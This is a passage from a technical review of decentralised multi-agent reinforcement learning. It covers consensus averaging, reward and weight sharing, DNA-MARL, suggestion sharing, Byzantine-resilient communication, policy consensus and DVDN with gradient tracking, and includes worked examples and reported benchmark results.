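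CM3 combines a similar curriculum with the corrected gradient. Yang and colleagues also train a single agent first and then add inputs for its teammates, but in the team phase they weight each action by its effect on every agent's goal. CM3 learned faster than independent actor-critic and COMA in all their tasks, including lane changes in a traffic simulator. It also had a central critic and pretraining from the single-agent phase, so its faster learning can't be attributed to the corrected gradient alone.

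## Estimating the team return by exchanging messages

An agent that can't observe its teammates' rewards can learn about those rewards from messages, even if it can communicate only with its nearest neighbours and there is no central trainer. Agents can exchange the weights of their critics, their rewards, their predicted returns, or proposals for one another's actions. Several of these methods use consensus averaging, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its number with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' numbers.

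### Averaging over a network

The weights have to be chosen with some care. Varela, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *Networked Agents in the Dark*, use the Metropolis weights. If $d(n)$ is the number of neighbours of agent $n$, two linked agents $n$ and $m$ give each other's numbers the weight

$$W(n,m) = \frac{1}{1 + \max(d(n), d(m))},$$

and each agent gives the remaining weight to its own number. To compute these weights, an agent only has to ask its neighbours how many neighbours they have.

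Suppose agents A, B and C stand in a line and hold the values 9, 0 and 3. A and C can each reach only B, so both links have a weight of 1/3. In the first round, A's value changes to $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 9 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 = 6$, B's to $(9 + 0 + 3)/3 = 4$ and C's to $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0 = 2$.

| Rounds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
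| 2 | 5.33 | 4 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 4.40 | 4 | 3.60 |
| 10 | 4.05 | 4 | 3.95 |

The numbers approach the mean, 4, and each round after the first removes a third of the remaining error. The method works because linked agents give each other equal weight, which keeps the total at 12. If each agent took the plain average of all the numbers it could see, the three would agree on $24/7 \approx 3.43$, because B's number would count for more than the others.

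The links can also change from round to round. The numbers still converge to the mean if the links are drawn at random and the possible links together connect all the agents. To compute the sum from the mean, an agent also needs the size of the team.

### Exchanging critic weights

In the algorithms of Zhang and colleagues, each agent has its own critic, updates it with its own reward, and then averages the critic's weights with its neighbours. The critic is linear, for example $V(s) = \phi(s)^\top v$, where $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state and $v$ is the list of weights. With the discounted TD error used so far, agent $i$ changes its weights by $\alpha\,(r_i + \gamma V(s') - V(s))\,\phi(s)$. If all agents start from the same $v$ and average fully, the result is

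$$v + \alpha\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_i + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\Big)\phi(s).$$

This is exactly the update a central learner would make with the team's average reward. Suppose two agents each have a single weight of 0, a feature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, and the episode ends after one step with rewards of 2 and 0. Their weights move to 0.2 and 0, which average to 0.1. A central learner would also move its weight from 0 to 0.1 using the mean reward of 1.

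Zhang and colleagues maximise the long-run average reward per step instead of a discounted sum, and give two algorithms. In the first, the critic evaluates joint actions, and each agent subtracts the average value over its own possible actions, much as COMA does. In the second, the critic evaluates only the state. A policy update based on an agent's own TD error would then leave out that agent's effects on its teammates, so the agents also train a model of the team's average reward. They average the model's weights in the same way and use its output in place of their own rewards. The agents do not send their rewards or policies in either algorithm. The convergence proofs cover only linear critics.

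The derivation also requires all agents to see the same state, so that $\phi(s)$ is the same for everyone. If each agent has only its own observation $o_i$, the averaged update becomes

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_i \big(r_i + \gamma V(o_i') - V(o_i)\big)\,\phi(o_i),$$

which is the update of a shared local critic trained on individual rewards. Such a critic predicts what an agent will earn itself, and not what the team will earn. Once the robots' weights agree, averaging them again has no effect, although robot A and robot B still predict different returns from their different positions.

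Averaging weights also fails for non-linear critics, as Varela and colleagues point out. For example, suppose two agents use the network $V(x) = u \max(0, wx)$, one with $w = 2$ and $u = 1$, and the other with $w = 1$ and $u = 2$. Both predict 2 for $x = 1$. Averaging their weights gives $w = u = 1.5$, which changes both predictions to 2.25 even though the agents already agreed on the correct value.

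### Exchanging rewards

Sending the rewards themselves avoids both problems. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (Benjamin and Abate, 2025) does this for very large teams. Mean-field control models many identical agents that affect one another only through the population's distribution over states. The agents aim to maximise their average return. In the selfish counterpart, a mean-field game, each agent maximises its own return.

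After every time step, each agent broadcasts its reward with an identifier. In later rounds it forwards everything it has collected, and at the end it averages the rewards, counting each identifier once. If A, B and C start with 9, 0 and 3 as before, their averages are 4.5, 4 and 1.5 after one round, and all exactly 4 after two. The result is exact once every reward has reached every agent, whereas consensus averaging only approaches the mean. But a message can grow to one entry per agent, and with too few rounds an agent can compute only the average of its own neighbourhood.

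Averaging the rewards turns a selfish problem into a cooperative one because a learner maximises the discounted sum of the rewards it receives. When each reward is the population's average, that sum is the population's average return. In the contribution game, contributing lowers an agent's own reward by 1 but raises the average reward by $\tfrac{1}{2}$, so agents that learned to hold back when trained on their own rewards now learn to contribute under the same learning rule.

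#### What the counting routine adds

Benjamin and Abate also let agents copy one another's policies. After each update, every agent runs its new policy for 20 steps, adds up its own discounted rewards, and broadcasts the total along with its network. Each agent then adopts a policy from its neighbourhood, and is more likely to choose one with a higher total.

They tested the full method with 500 agents on a 20 × 20 grid. In two of the six games, the agents had to gather, either anywhere or at one of four targets. In the other four they had to spread out, for example over several targets or around a ring. The baselines were independent learning and a method they call centralised, in which every agent received a single agent's update. With one round of communication, the networked agents clearly beat the independent ones in all six games, whatever their broadcast range. They also beat the centralised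 learner in the four spreading games, but did worse than it in the gathering games if their range was short.

With ten rounds of communication instead of one, short-range teams did almost as well as long-range teams in the gathering games. In some of the spreading games, short-range teams did slightly worse with the extra rounds, because more communication made their policies too similar. Going from 10 to 50 rounds changed little. Even when 90 per cent of links failed, returns differed only slightly in most cases. These tests varied the rounds for all types of message together, so they don't isolate the effect of exchanging rewards.

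Benjamin and Abate's ablations, which removed or replaced one part of the method at a time, suggest that this effect was small. When networked agents learned from their own rewards alone, they did only slightly worse, mainly at long range. When all agents received the true average reward, neither the networked nor the independent agents improved. Benjamin and Abate take this as evidence that the counting routine already estimates the average well enough, but also conclude that policy copying mattered most in these games.

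The independent agents failed even with the true average, which is consistent with the credit assignment problem: when agents share a common reward, each has difficulty telling how its own actions affected it. If the rewards of 500 agents vary independently and by the same amount, an agent's own reward accounts for only 0.2 per cent of the variance of the average.

Copying avoids this problem by comparing the agents' own returns, but this creates a different risk. In the contribution game, a lone contributor earns less than its teammate, so it would probably copy the teammate's policy, and the team would end up with nothing. The theorems of Benjamin and Abate exclude such games because they assume that a policy has an inherent quality, and that teammates affect its return only through how many of them follow it. So the six games show that copying works well when individual success is a good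 guide to what helps the team, but they don't test whether exchanging rewards can overcome a conflict of interest.

### Exchanging predicted returns in DNA-MARL

DNA-MARL, the method of Varela and colleagues, is meant for agents with individual rewards and partial observations. The name stands for "double networked averaging", because the agents average their predicted returns as well as their networks' weights. The actor-critic version repeats these steps:

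1. Each agent acts for an episode and records its own observations, actions and rewards.
2. For every time step, it computes a target from its own reward and its critic's next prediction, $y_{i,t} = r_{i,t} + \gamma V_i(o_{i,t+1})$.
3. The agents exchange their lists of targets for $K$ rounds of consensus averaging. This gives agent $i$ an averaged target $\bar{y}_{i,t}$ for each time step.
4. Each agent adjusts its critic so that the prediction from its own observation moves closer to the averaged target.
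5. It updates its policy with $\bar{y}_{i,t} - V_i(o_{i,t})$ as the advantage.
6. At regular intervals, the agents also average the weights of their critics and policies, which imitates parameter sharing.

The agents communicate only between training episodes, and once trained they act without exchanging messages. They never send observations. Only weight averaging requires the agents to have the same observation and action spaces.

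Because the averaged target includes the teammates' rewards, step 5 also gives a robot credit for stepping aside so that a teammate can deliver.

#### How many rounds are enough

With $K = 0$ the agents are independent learners, and with a large $K$ they all train on the team average. Varela and colleagues let one randomly chosen pair of agents communicate in each round, and both agents replace their current values with the average of the two. In a team of three, after one round, an agent's own target has an average weight of 2/3 and each teammate's has 1/6. After five rounds, the average weights are about 0.35 and 0.32.

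One round therefore falls far short of full cooperation. It gives a teammate's reward only a quarter of the weight of an agent's own, and in the contribution game agents held back at any weight below one half. Varela and colleagues tried 1, 5 and 10 rounds when tuning the method, and chose 5 for the actor-critic version and 1 for a Q-learning version. They give no scores for the other settings.

#### A side effect of averaging predictions

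Averaging predictions has a cost that averaging rewards does not. Suppose the robots never affect one another, and let $f(o)$ be the part of a robot's prediction that depends on its own observation. With a correct prediction of the team's average return, $f(o) = \mathbb{E}[r/N + \gamma f(o')]$. In DNA-MARL, the robot's own next prediction makes up only $1/N$ of the averaged target, and the teammates' predictions contain no information about what this robot sees. The critic therefore learns

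$$f(o) = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma f(o')\big].$$

The robot discounts its own future deliveries by $\gamma/N$ per step instead of $\gamma$. With four robots and $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is about 0.25, so a delivery a few steps ahead has almost no influence on the prediction.

The effect is milder in the experiments because the actor-critic targets there include five or ten steps of recorded rewards before the critic's prediction, so the extra factor of $1/N$ applies only once every five or ten steps. Agents could avoid this factor by averaging only their rewards and then each adding their own next prediction. However, averaging the predictions too makes the target less noisy, because it includes what teammates can observe about their own future rewards.

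#### Results

Varela and colleagues used two groups of tasks. In level-based foraging, three or four agents see two cells in each direction and collect fruit, some of which takes several agents to pick up. Only the agents that pick up a fruit earn a reward. The second group has three particle tasks with continuous movement. In Adversary, two agents protect a landmark from an opponent. In Spread, three agents move to landmarks without colliding. In Tag, three predators chase a faster prey, and only the one that catches it earns 10 points.

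The table compares the actor-critic version with three other actor-critic learners. The central learner has a common reward, a central critic and shared parameters. The second baseline follows the second algorithm of Zhang and colleagues and averages critic weights. Each score is the highest average return over 41 checkpoints, with ten random seeds per method.

| Task | Central learner | DNA-MARL | Averaged critic weights | Independent learners |
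|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Adversary | 17.39 | 17.68 | 16.46 | 16.30 |
| Spread | −92.19 | −91.96 | −93.49 | −94.39 |
| Tag | 26.63 | 26.09 | 19.63 | 19.10 |

DNA-MARL performed nearly as well as the central learner in every test, while averaging critic weights was at best slightly better than learning alone and sometimes worse. The poor results from averaging fit the argument that a critic with averaged weights and local inputs doesn't predict the team's return.

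The comparison is less fair in the particle tasks than in foraging. According to the listed settings, DNA-MARL and the central learner used recurrent networks in the particle tasks, while the two weaker methods used networks with no memory of earlier observations. This may explain some of the large gap in Tag. In foraging, all four methods used recurrent networks, and DNA-MARL led independent learners by 0.04 to 0.07.

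The ablations compare a team that averaged only critic weights, one that also averaged predicted returns, and one that averaged policy weights as well. Averaging predicted returns as well as critic weights improved the actor-critic version in four of the six tasks, including Tag and hard foraging.

The Q-learning version benefited much less. It scored 0.51 in hard foraging, compared with 0.42 for independent Q-learning and 0.56 for VDN, but most of its gain came from averaging weights. Averaging predicted returns lowered its foraging scores. In Tag it scored 15.8, about the same as independent Q-learning (15.5), while VDN scored 23.3. In Adversary and Spread, independent Q-learning scored best of all the Q-learning methods.

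Varela and colleagues suspect that the best foraging agents walk to the nearest fruit and ignore one another. That doesn't explain why averaging predicted returns helped the actor-critic version in the same environment. Another possible reason is that the Q-learning version used only one round of averaging, so its targets were mostly the agents' own. But one round was the setting that performed best in tuning, which suggests that more averaging wouldn't have helped.

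### Exchanging proposed actions

Rewards and predicted returns can be sensitive. For example, a household on a shared electricity grid may not want to reveal how much it values a warm living room at six o'clock. Jin, Wei and Montana (2024), in *Achieving Collective Welfare in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Suggestion Sharing*, therefore let agents suggest actions to one another instead.

Each agent $i$ learns its own policy and, for each neighbour $j$, a suggested policy, which is a distribution over actions for $j$ to follow. It trains all of these to increase its own return. One penalty keeps its suggestions close to the neighbours' actual policies, and another keeps its own policy close to the neighbours' suggestions for it. The penalties require each agent to send its neighbours its own action probabilities as well as its suggestions, although Jin and colleagues say in the abstract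 that agents exchange only suggestions. All agents observe the full state.

The contribution game shows how a suggestion can replace a reward. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the agents' contribution probabilities, $q_2$ agent 1's suggestion to agent 2, and $q_1$ agent 2's suggestion to agent 1. In a simplified version of the method, agent 1 maximises

$$2q_2 - p_1 - \rho\,(q_2 - p_2)^2 - \rho\,(p_1 - q_1)^2,$$

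where $\rho$ is the strength of the penalties. Agent 1 raises its suggestion until $q_2 - p_2 = 1/\rho$, and agent 2 does the same for $q_1$. The last penalty then pushes $p_1$ upwards at a rate of $2\rho\,(q_1 - p_1) = 2$. Together with the $-1$ from agent 1's own cost, the derivative is $+1$, which is the correct derivative of the team return. The suggestion has conveyed exactly the benefit to agent 2 that agent 1's own reward leaves out.

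But a suggestion can't exceed a probability of 1, so the push weakens as the agents approach full cooperation. If $\rho > \tfrac{1}{2}$, they settle at a contribution probability of $1 - 1/(2\rho)$, which is 0.9 for $\rho = 5$. If $\rho < \tfrac{1}{2}$, they don't contribute at all.

Jin and colleagues derive the method from a lower bound on the team return:

$$J(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{new}}) \ge J(\boldsymbol{\pi}_{\text{old}}) + \sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^i}\big[A_i(s,\mathbf{a})\big] - C\,D_{\text{change}} - D_{\text{gap}} - f.$$

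Here $\tilde{\boldsymbol{\pi}}^i$ combines agent $i$'s own policy with its suggestions to the others, $D_{\text{change}}$ measures how far the agents' policies have moved, and $D_{\text{gap}}$ measures how far the suggestions are from the real policies. The term $f$ doesn't depend on the new policies, so Jin and colleagues drop it from the optimisation. But $f$ weakens the bound considerably. If no agent changes its policy and all suggestions match the real policies, the bound guarantees only that the new return is at least the old return minus $f$. An update that raises the bound by less than $f$ could therefore lower the team return. Since $f$ is proportional to the number of joint actions, it can also be very large.

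The four test environments include conflicts of interest. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, but only eating apples earns a reward. In a predation task with eight agents, each gets $-1$ if all approach the prey and $-15$ if none does. If only some approach, those agents get $-16$ and the others get 0. An agent is better off staying away whatever the others do, although the team does best if everyone approaches. Jin and colleagues report that suggestion sharing performed competitively with methods that exchange values or policies, or add artificial rewards for cooperation. They built the baselines on the same version of PPO, so differences between the methods should come mainly from what the agents exchange.

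### False messages

All these methods assume that the messages are true. If C in the line of three reports 30 instead of 3 at the start and then follows the rules, the agents converge to 13 instead of 4. A single false starting value shifts the average by the size of the error divided by the number of agents, so it affects large teams less. But if C keeps sending 30 in every round, A and B converge to 30, as would the other agents in a team of any size. A robot with a stuck transmitter could therefore make the whole team converge to its own critic.

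The usual defence is a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme numbers an agent receives. If three honest neighbours send 2, 3 and 4 and a faulty one sends 30, dropping the highest and lowest numbers leaves an average of 3.5. That is much closer to the honest average of 3 than the untrimmed average of 9.75, but it is still wrong. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why learners with such filters end up only near the result they would reach without an attack. First, a false number within the normal range gets through. Second, each agent filters separately, so agent A may accept agent B's number while B rejects A's. Linked agents then no longer give each other the equal weights that kept the total constant in consensus averaging.

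A Byzantine fault is one that can produce any behaviour, including the most harmful. Lee and Panagou's method adds a cross-check to Zhang and colleagues' second algorithm. Each agent sends the weights of its critic and reward model to its neighbours, which pass them on once. An agent therefore receives several copies of the same message by different routes and uses the message only if enough copies agree.

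Suppose an attacker can alter or block at most $F$ transmissions per time step. The routes between two agents are the direct link, if there is one, and one route through each common neighbour. The guarantee requires a number $r > 2F$ that meets two conditions. Every pair of agents must have either at least $r$ routes or at most $r - 2F - 1$, and the pairs with at least $r$ routes must connect the whole team. An agent then accepts a message if at least $r - F$ copies agree.

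For $F = 1$ and $r = 3$, every pair must have at least three routes or none, and two matching copies are enough for an agent to accept a message. The attacker can spoil one of three true copies, which leaves two, and can forge only one false copy. Agents therefore accept every true message they need and no false ones. The line of three agents has only one route between any two of them, so it can't tolerate even one false transmission.

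Under these conditions, Lee and Panagou prove that the critics and reward models converge with probability 1 to the same weights as without an attack. The policies converge to a stable point of the attack-free learning dynamics, though this point may be only a local optimum. The proof also assumes that the critics and reward models are linear, rewards are bounded, learning rates shrink suitably, and every agent sees the full state and the joint action.

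Checking whether a network of $n$ agents meets the condition on routes takes at most on the order of $n^3$ steps, whereas no efficient check is known for the condition that many earlier methods need. Finding a suitable network may be harder in practice. Lee and Panagou's construction links each of $r$ hub agents to every other agent. With ten agents, this uses 24 of the 45 possible links for $F = 1$ and 35 for $F = 2$. Robots with short-range radios could hardly form such a network.

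In a simulation, ten agents had to form a circle around a landmark while an attacker falsified one or two transmissions. The agents used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. The new method reached the same rewards under attack as the original algorithm did without one, while two earlier defences, one of them a trimmed mean, ended with visibly lower rewards. But the communication networks came from the hub construction, in which every pair of agents has at least $r$ routes. This let each agent average the weights of all ten agents at every exchange, so the test gives little evidence about sparse networks.

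The guarantee covers only corrupted links, and Lee and Panagou assume that every agent is honest. A robot with a broken reward sensor would send the same wrong weights by every route, so the copies would all match and its teammates would accept them. Lee and Panagou cite an earlier result that learning optimal policies is generally impossible if agents can be Byzantine. The guarantees available against a faulty agent come from the trimmed mean and related filters, which lead only to the neighbourhood of the right answer.

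## Keeping the agents' networks alike without a central trainer

Without a central trainer, robots A and B each train only on their own trips, so their networks differ after a single update even if they started out identical. A then no longer benefits from B's experience, and it can't use its own network to work out what B would do.

Even when the agents' gradients agree on average, random differences between their data add up. If the noise in each gradient has a standard deviation of 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, a typical weight differs by about 0.14 between A and B after 10,000 updates. The gap can also widen because different weights lead to different behaviour, and so to different data. In the charging bay, this drift leads separate robots to settle into fixed roles, which helps the team, so preventing it would lose that benefit.

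The simplest remedy is for agents to average their policy weights with their neighbours'. *A Decentralized Policy Gradient Approach to Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the update

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \sum_j W(i,j)\,\theta_j + \alpha g_i,$$

where $g_i$ is agent $i$'s own gradient. The averaging pulls the agents together and the gradient steps pull them apart. Suppose two agents have constant gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, and each gives the other's weights a share of one quarter. Each round halves the gap and then adds $\alpha(g_1 - g_2)$, so the gap settles at $2\alpha(g_1 - g_2)$. It stops growing, but it vanishes only if the learning rate shrinks to zero.

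### What sending everything would cost

Agents could keep their networks identical by each sending all its weights to every other agent and averaging the results. In a navigation task that Chen and colleagues use, each of 30 agents observes 44 numbers and chooses among five actions. Its policy network has two hidden layers of 128 units, and so about 23,000 weights. Sending every agent's weights to all the others takes $30 \times 29 = 870$ messages containing 20 million numbers, or about 80 megabytes. Doing this once per episode for 40,000 episodes would take 3.2 terabytes for the policies alone.

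Agents can send less data by sharing their experience instead of their weights. If they all start with the same weights and process the same data in the same order, they compute the same updates. In this task, an agent's observations, actions and rewards over a 25-step episode come to about 1,150 numbers, a twentieth of the size of its policy. But every agent then has to train on the data of all 30, so the team does the central trainer's work 30 times over. If the observations were camera images, the messages would also be much larger.

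Exchanging weights only with neighbours reduces the traffic without multiplying the computation. On a ring of 30 agents, one exchange takes 60 messages, compared with 870 if every agent sends its weights to every other, but the agents' networks are only approximately alike.

### Policy consensus

Chen and colleagues' method, policy consensus, averages the weights of both the critics and the policies. Let $\omega_i$ be agent $i$'s critic weights and $\theta_i$ its policy weights. After each time step, the agent updates both from its own reward and then averages them:

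$$\tilde\omega_i = \omega_i + \beta_\omega\, \delta_i\, \nabla_\omega Q(s, \mathbf{a}; \omega_i), \qquad \omega_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_\omega(i,j)\, \tilde\omega_j,$$

$$\tilde\theta_i = \theta_i + \beta_\theta\, Q(s, \mathbf{a}; \omega_i)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_i \mid o_i; \theta_i), \qquad \theta_i \leftarrow \sum_j c_\theta(i,j)\, \tilde\theta_j.$$

Averaging the policies is new, but the critic update follows Zhang and colleagues, so each critic learns the value of the team's average reward.

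Chen and colleagues prove that all critics converge to the same weights and all policies to the same weights, with probability 1. The theorem assumes the following:

- There are finitely many states and actions, and rewards are bounded. Under any joint policy, every state can lead to every other, without a fixed cycle.
- Every agent sees the full state, and the critic is linear in features that aren't redundant.
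- The learning rates shrink at suitable speeds, and the policy's shrinks faster than the critic's.
- The averaging weights preserve the team's mean on average, don't depend on the current data, and connect the team well enough.
- The critic weights stay bounded, and the policy weights stay in a bounded region.

The last condition concerns the algorithm's own behaviour, which is hard to check in advance. The average policy update is zero at the limit, but the limit needn't be a stationary point of the true return, because a linear critic may predict that return badly. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence.

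The proof doesn't use Chen and colleagues' flawed claim that identical agents lose nothing by sharing a policy, so the charging-bay counterexample doesn't refute it. But the proof is little help in that example. If the robots' probabilities of leaving were 0.6 and 0.4, a step of size 0.1 would move them to 0.62 and 0.38. Full averaging would then set both to 0.5, so the robots would agree perfectly but get out half the time.

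#### Deciding when to send weights

Chen and colleagues relax most of these conditions for neural networks. An agent sees only its ten nearest teammates, and its critic also takes as input the observations and actions that some of them send. A small network selects the senders, and a penalty keeps the share of teammates selected near a chosen rate, 50 per cent in the main tests.

The agents exchange weights at most once per episode. Each agent first decides whether to average its weights with a teammate's. If so, it picks one teammate and moves its weights to the midpoint between the two sets. It makes both choices with a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which option works best. The algorithm favours options that led to high returns compared with the last ten episodes. It also discourages frequent averaging by giving an agent that often averages a smaller reward for a good episode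 and a larger penalty for a bad one.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with 15 and 30 agents in three tasks: navigating to landmarks, pushing a large ball and catching prey. Agents that sent everything to everyone clearly beat independent learners in all three. With the bandit, agents exchanged weights about 95 per cent less often than with full communication, and did about as well in several tasks. They also beat agents that communicated the same amount but chose partners at random in almost all tasks. In the pushing task, agents that chose partners at random did hardly better than agents that didn't communicate.

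The 95 per cent saving applies only to weights. In the navigation task, five teammates' observations and actions come to about 5,600 numbers per agent per episode. If an agent fetches a 23,000-weight policy in one episode out of twenty, that averages about 1,150 numbers per episode, and a critic of similar size would double it. When agents rarely send weights, observations and actions make up most of the traffic.

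Averaging policies always helped when communication was sparse, but with full communication it sometimes hurt, notably when the agents had to catch prey. Chen and colleagues suggest that averaging reduces exploration because agents with the same policy try fewer different things. In a small test game that met the definition of homogeneity, averaging sped up learning only slightly, with both 10 and 50 agents.

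### The summed TD error in DVDN

*Distributed Value Decomposition Networks with Networked Agents* (Varela, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) shows that the central trainer in VDN sends each agent only one number per time step. The paper's method, DVDN, lets agents estimate this number by exchanging messages.

Each agent $i$ has a TD error based on the common reward $r$:

$$\delta_i = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(o_i', b) - Q_i(o_i, a_i).$$

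VDN minimises the square of the sum, $(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_N)^2$. With the targets held fixed, only $Q_i(o_i, a_i)$ depends on agent $i$'s weights $\omega_i$, so the gradient is

$$-2\,\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{N} \delta_j\Big)\,\nabla_{\omega_i} Q_i(o_i, a_i).$$

An independent Q-learner uses the same formula with $\delta_i$ in place of the sum. The rest of the update is local, so an agent that knows the sum can make VDN's update by itself.

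Here the sum counts the common reward $N$ times, so the agents' outputs add up to $N$ times the team return, and their average estimates the return. If each agent used its individual reward instead, the sum would contain every reward once, so exchanging TD errors could also supply each agent with the rewards it doesn't receive. Varela and colleagues tested only common rewards.

To estimate the sum, each agent averages its TD error with its neighbours' and multiplies the result by $N$:

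$$\hat\delta_i = N \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \delta_j.$$

The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ are the Metropolis weights from consensus averaging. Many rounds of averaging would give the exact sum, but DVDN uses only one round per update. Suppose agents A, B and C are connected in a line and have TD errors of 0.9, 0 and 0.3. The true sum is 1.2, but their estimates are 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. A counts its own error twice, B's once and C's not at all. If C's error were $-1.5$, the sum would be $-0.6$, but A would still compute 1.8 and raise a value that VDN would lower.

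In the experiments, the network changes at random but always connects the whole team. Three agents can form four such networks. If all four are equally likely, an agent counts its own error 1.5 times on average and each teammate's 0.75 times. One round therefore conveys much more about the teammates than in DNA-MARL, where only one pair communicated per round.

### Aligning weights with gradient tracking

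DVDN's agents can have different networks. For homogeneous agents, a second version adds gradient tracking, a technique from distributed optimisation. Each agent keeps an estimate $z_i$ of the team's average gradient, and uses it in place of its own gradient $g_i$:

$$z_i^{(k)} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, z_j^{(k-1)} + g_i^{(k)} - g_i^{(k-1)}, \qquad \omega_i^{(k)} = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, \omega_j^{(k-1)} - \eta\, z_i^{(k)}.$$

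At the first update, $z_i$ is agent $i$'s own gradient. Averaging leaves the sum of the $z_i$ unchanged, and the correction adds the total change in the agents' gradients to that sum. The $z_i$ therefore always add up to the sum of the current gradients, and if the $z_i$ are all equal, each is the average gradient.

For example, let two agents predict $Q_i = \omega_i x_i$, with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$. Both start with $\omega_i = 0.2$, the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.01, and the episode ends after one step with a common reward of 1. The TD errors are $1 - 0.2 = 0.8$ and $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Two linked agents give each other a weight of one half, so one round gives both the exact sum, 1.4. Their gradients are $-2 \times 1.4 \times 1 = -2.8$ and $-2 \times 1.4 \times 2 = -5.6$. The table shows this update and the next one, in the same situation.

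| | Agent 1, first update | Agent 2, first update | Agent 1, second update | Agent 2, second update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own TD error | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.772 | 0.488 |
| Estimated sum | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Own gradient $g_i$ | −2.8 | −5.6 | −2.52 | −5.04 |
| Tracked gradient $z_i$ | −2.8 | −5.6 | −3.92 | −3.64 |
| New weight | 0.228 | 0.256 | 0.2812 | 0.2784 |

The first update moves the agents' weights 0.028 apart. In the second, the agents average their weights to 0.242 and take nearly equal steps, which leaves a gap of 0.0028. If they had averaged their weights but each used its own gradient, the gap would have been nine times as large.

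Varela and colleagues believe they are the first to use gradient tracking for policy iteration in reinforcement learning, though closely related methods had already used it. Jiang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *MDPGT*, used it with averaged policy weights, and *Decentralized Natural Policy Gradient with Variance Reduction for Collaborative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combined it with a different kind of policy gradient. In a navigation task with five agents, MDPGT overtook the same method without tracking after about 15,000 iterations, and its rewards varied less. It performed about equally well on a fully connected network, a ring and a bipartite network.

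Gradient tracking makes agents follow a common direction, but whether that direction is good for the team depends on what goes into each agent's gradient. In MDPGT, an agent's gradient contains only its own rewards and actions, so in the contribution game both gradients would be $-1$. Their average would also be $-1$, and tracking would lead both agents to stop contributing.

### Ten tasks

Varela and colleagues tested DVDN in level-based foraging, in the three particle tasks they had used for DNA-MARL, and in four tasks from MARBLER, a simulator of physical robots. In Arctic Transport, two drones guide two ground robots across ice and water. In Material Transport, two fast robots and two strong ones unload two zones. In Predator Captures Prey, two robots can sense prey and two can catch it. In Warehouse, three red and three green robots carry loads between zones of their own colour. The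 scores are peak average returns, as for DNA-MARL.

| Task | Independent Q-learning | DVDN | VDN | DVDN with gradient tracking | VDN with shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, easy | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Foraging, medium | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Foraging, hard | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Adversary | 9.26 | 10.05 | 8.82 | 8.66 | 8.73 |
| Spread | −135.81 | −137.44 | −144.05 | −131.62 | −141.45 |
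| Tag | 23.00 | 31.41 | 18.33 | 15.99 | 23.18 |
| Arctic Transport | −43.51 | −37.56 | −30.93 | −49.50 | −28.55 |
| Material Transport | 12.81 | 18.07 | 21.82 | 17.32 | 21.94 |
| Predator Captures Prey | 130.72 | 133.02 | 125.10 | 124.36 | 125.27 |
| Warehouse | 21.99 | 28.74 | 23.65 | 29.54 | 28.79 |

DVDN without gradient tracking equalled or beat VDN in six tasks. It clearly beat independent Q-learning in three of the four robot tasks and practically tied with it in foraging. With gradient tracking, DVDN beat independent Q-learning in six tasks (Varela and colleagues count five). In foraging, it closed 60 to 70 per cent of the gap between independent Q-learning and VDN with shared weights.

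Some of these differences have other causes. During the foraging evaluations, independent Q-learners chose a random action 5 per cent of the time, while the two methods that aligned or shared weights never did, which probably exaggerates their lead. In the particle tasks, both versions of DVDN had recurrent networks, which gave them a memory that the other methods lacked. In Tag, DVDN scored highly because two predators fled beyond the edge of the arena and the prey, which had never encountered this in its own training, stood still while the third predator kept bumping into it.

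Varela and colleagues also tested the method's two parts, gradient tracking and the summed TD error, separately. Gradient tracking alone did better than independent learning in easy and medium foraging and in Spread, but worse in Adversary, Tag and three of the robot tasks. It had little effect in Material Transport, where the summed TD error produced the gain. In hard foraging, the summed TD error alone lowered the score, but adding it to gradient tracking raised the score.

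In Arctic Transport, DVDN with gradient tracking had the worst score and VDN with shared weights had the best. The robots have fixed roles, which could make aligned weights a poor fit, but differences in role can't be the whole explanation because shared weights did so well. Varela and colleagues suspect a difference between the two methods' loss functions, and the error from using a single averaging round could also contribute.

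### What remains of the guarantees

VDN's gradient formula holds for any differentiable network, but the rest of DVDN has less theoretical support. One averaging round doesn't give the exact sum of TD errors, and nothing ensures that the agents end up with equal weights. The losses aren't convex, so even a perfectly tracked gradient may lead to a poor solution. The data also change as the agents learn, whereas standard gradient tracking assumes fixed functions. In practice, each agent passes its tracked gradient through Adam, an optimiser that rescales every weight's step according to past gradients. Agents with equal tracked gradients can therefore still take different steps.

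Averaging the weights of neural networks is less risky when the weights are close. In the earlier example of two networks $V(x) = u \max(0, wx)$, averaging changed a prediction of 2 to 2.25. If their weights $(w, u)$ were $(1.51, 1.49)$ and $(1.49, 1.51)$, the prediction at $x = 1$ would change only from 2.2499 to 2.25. This is a reason to start the agents with the same weights and average often, but DVDN allows them to start with different random weights.

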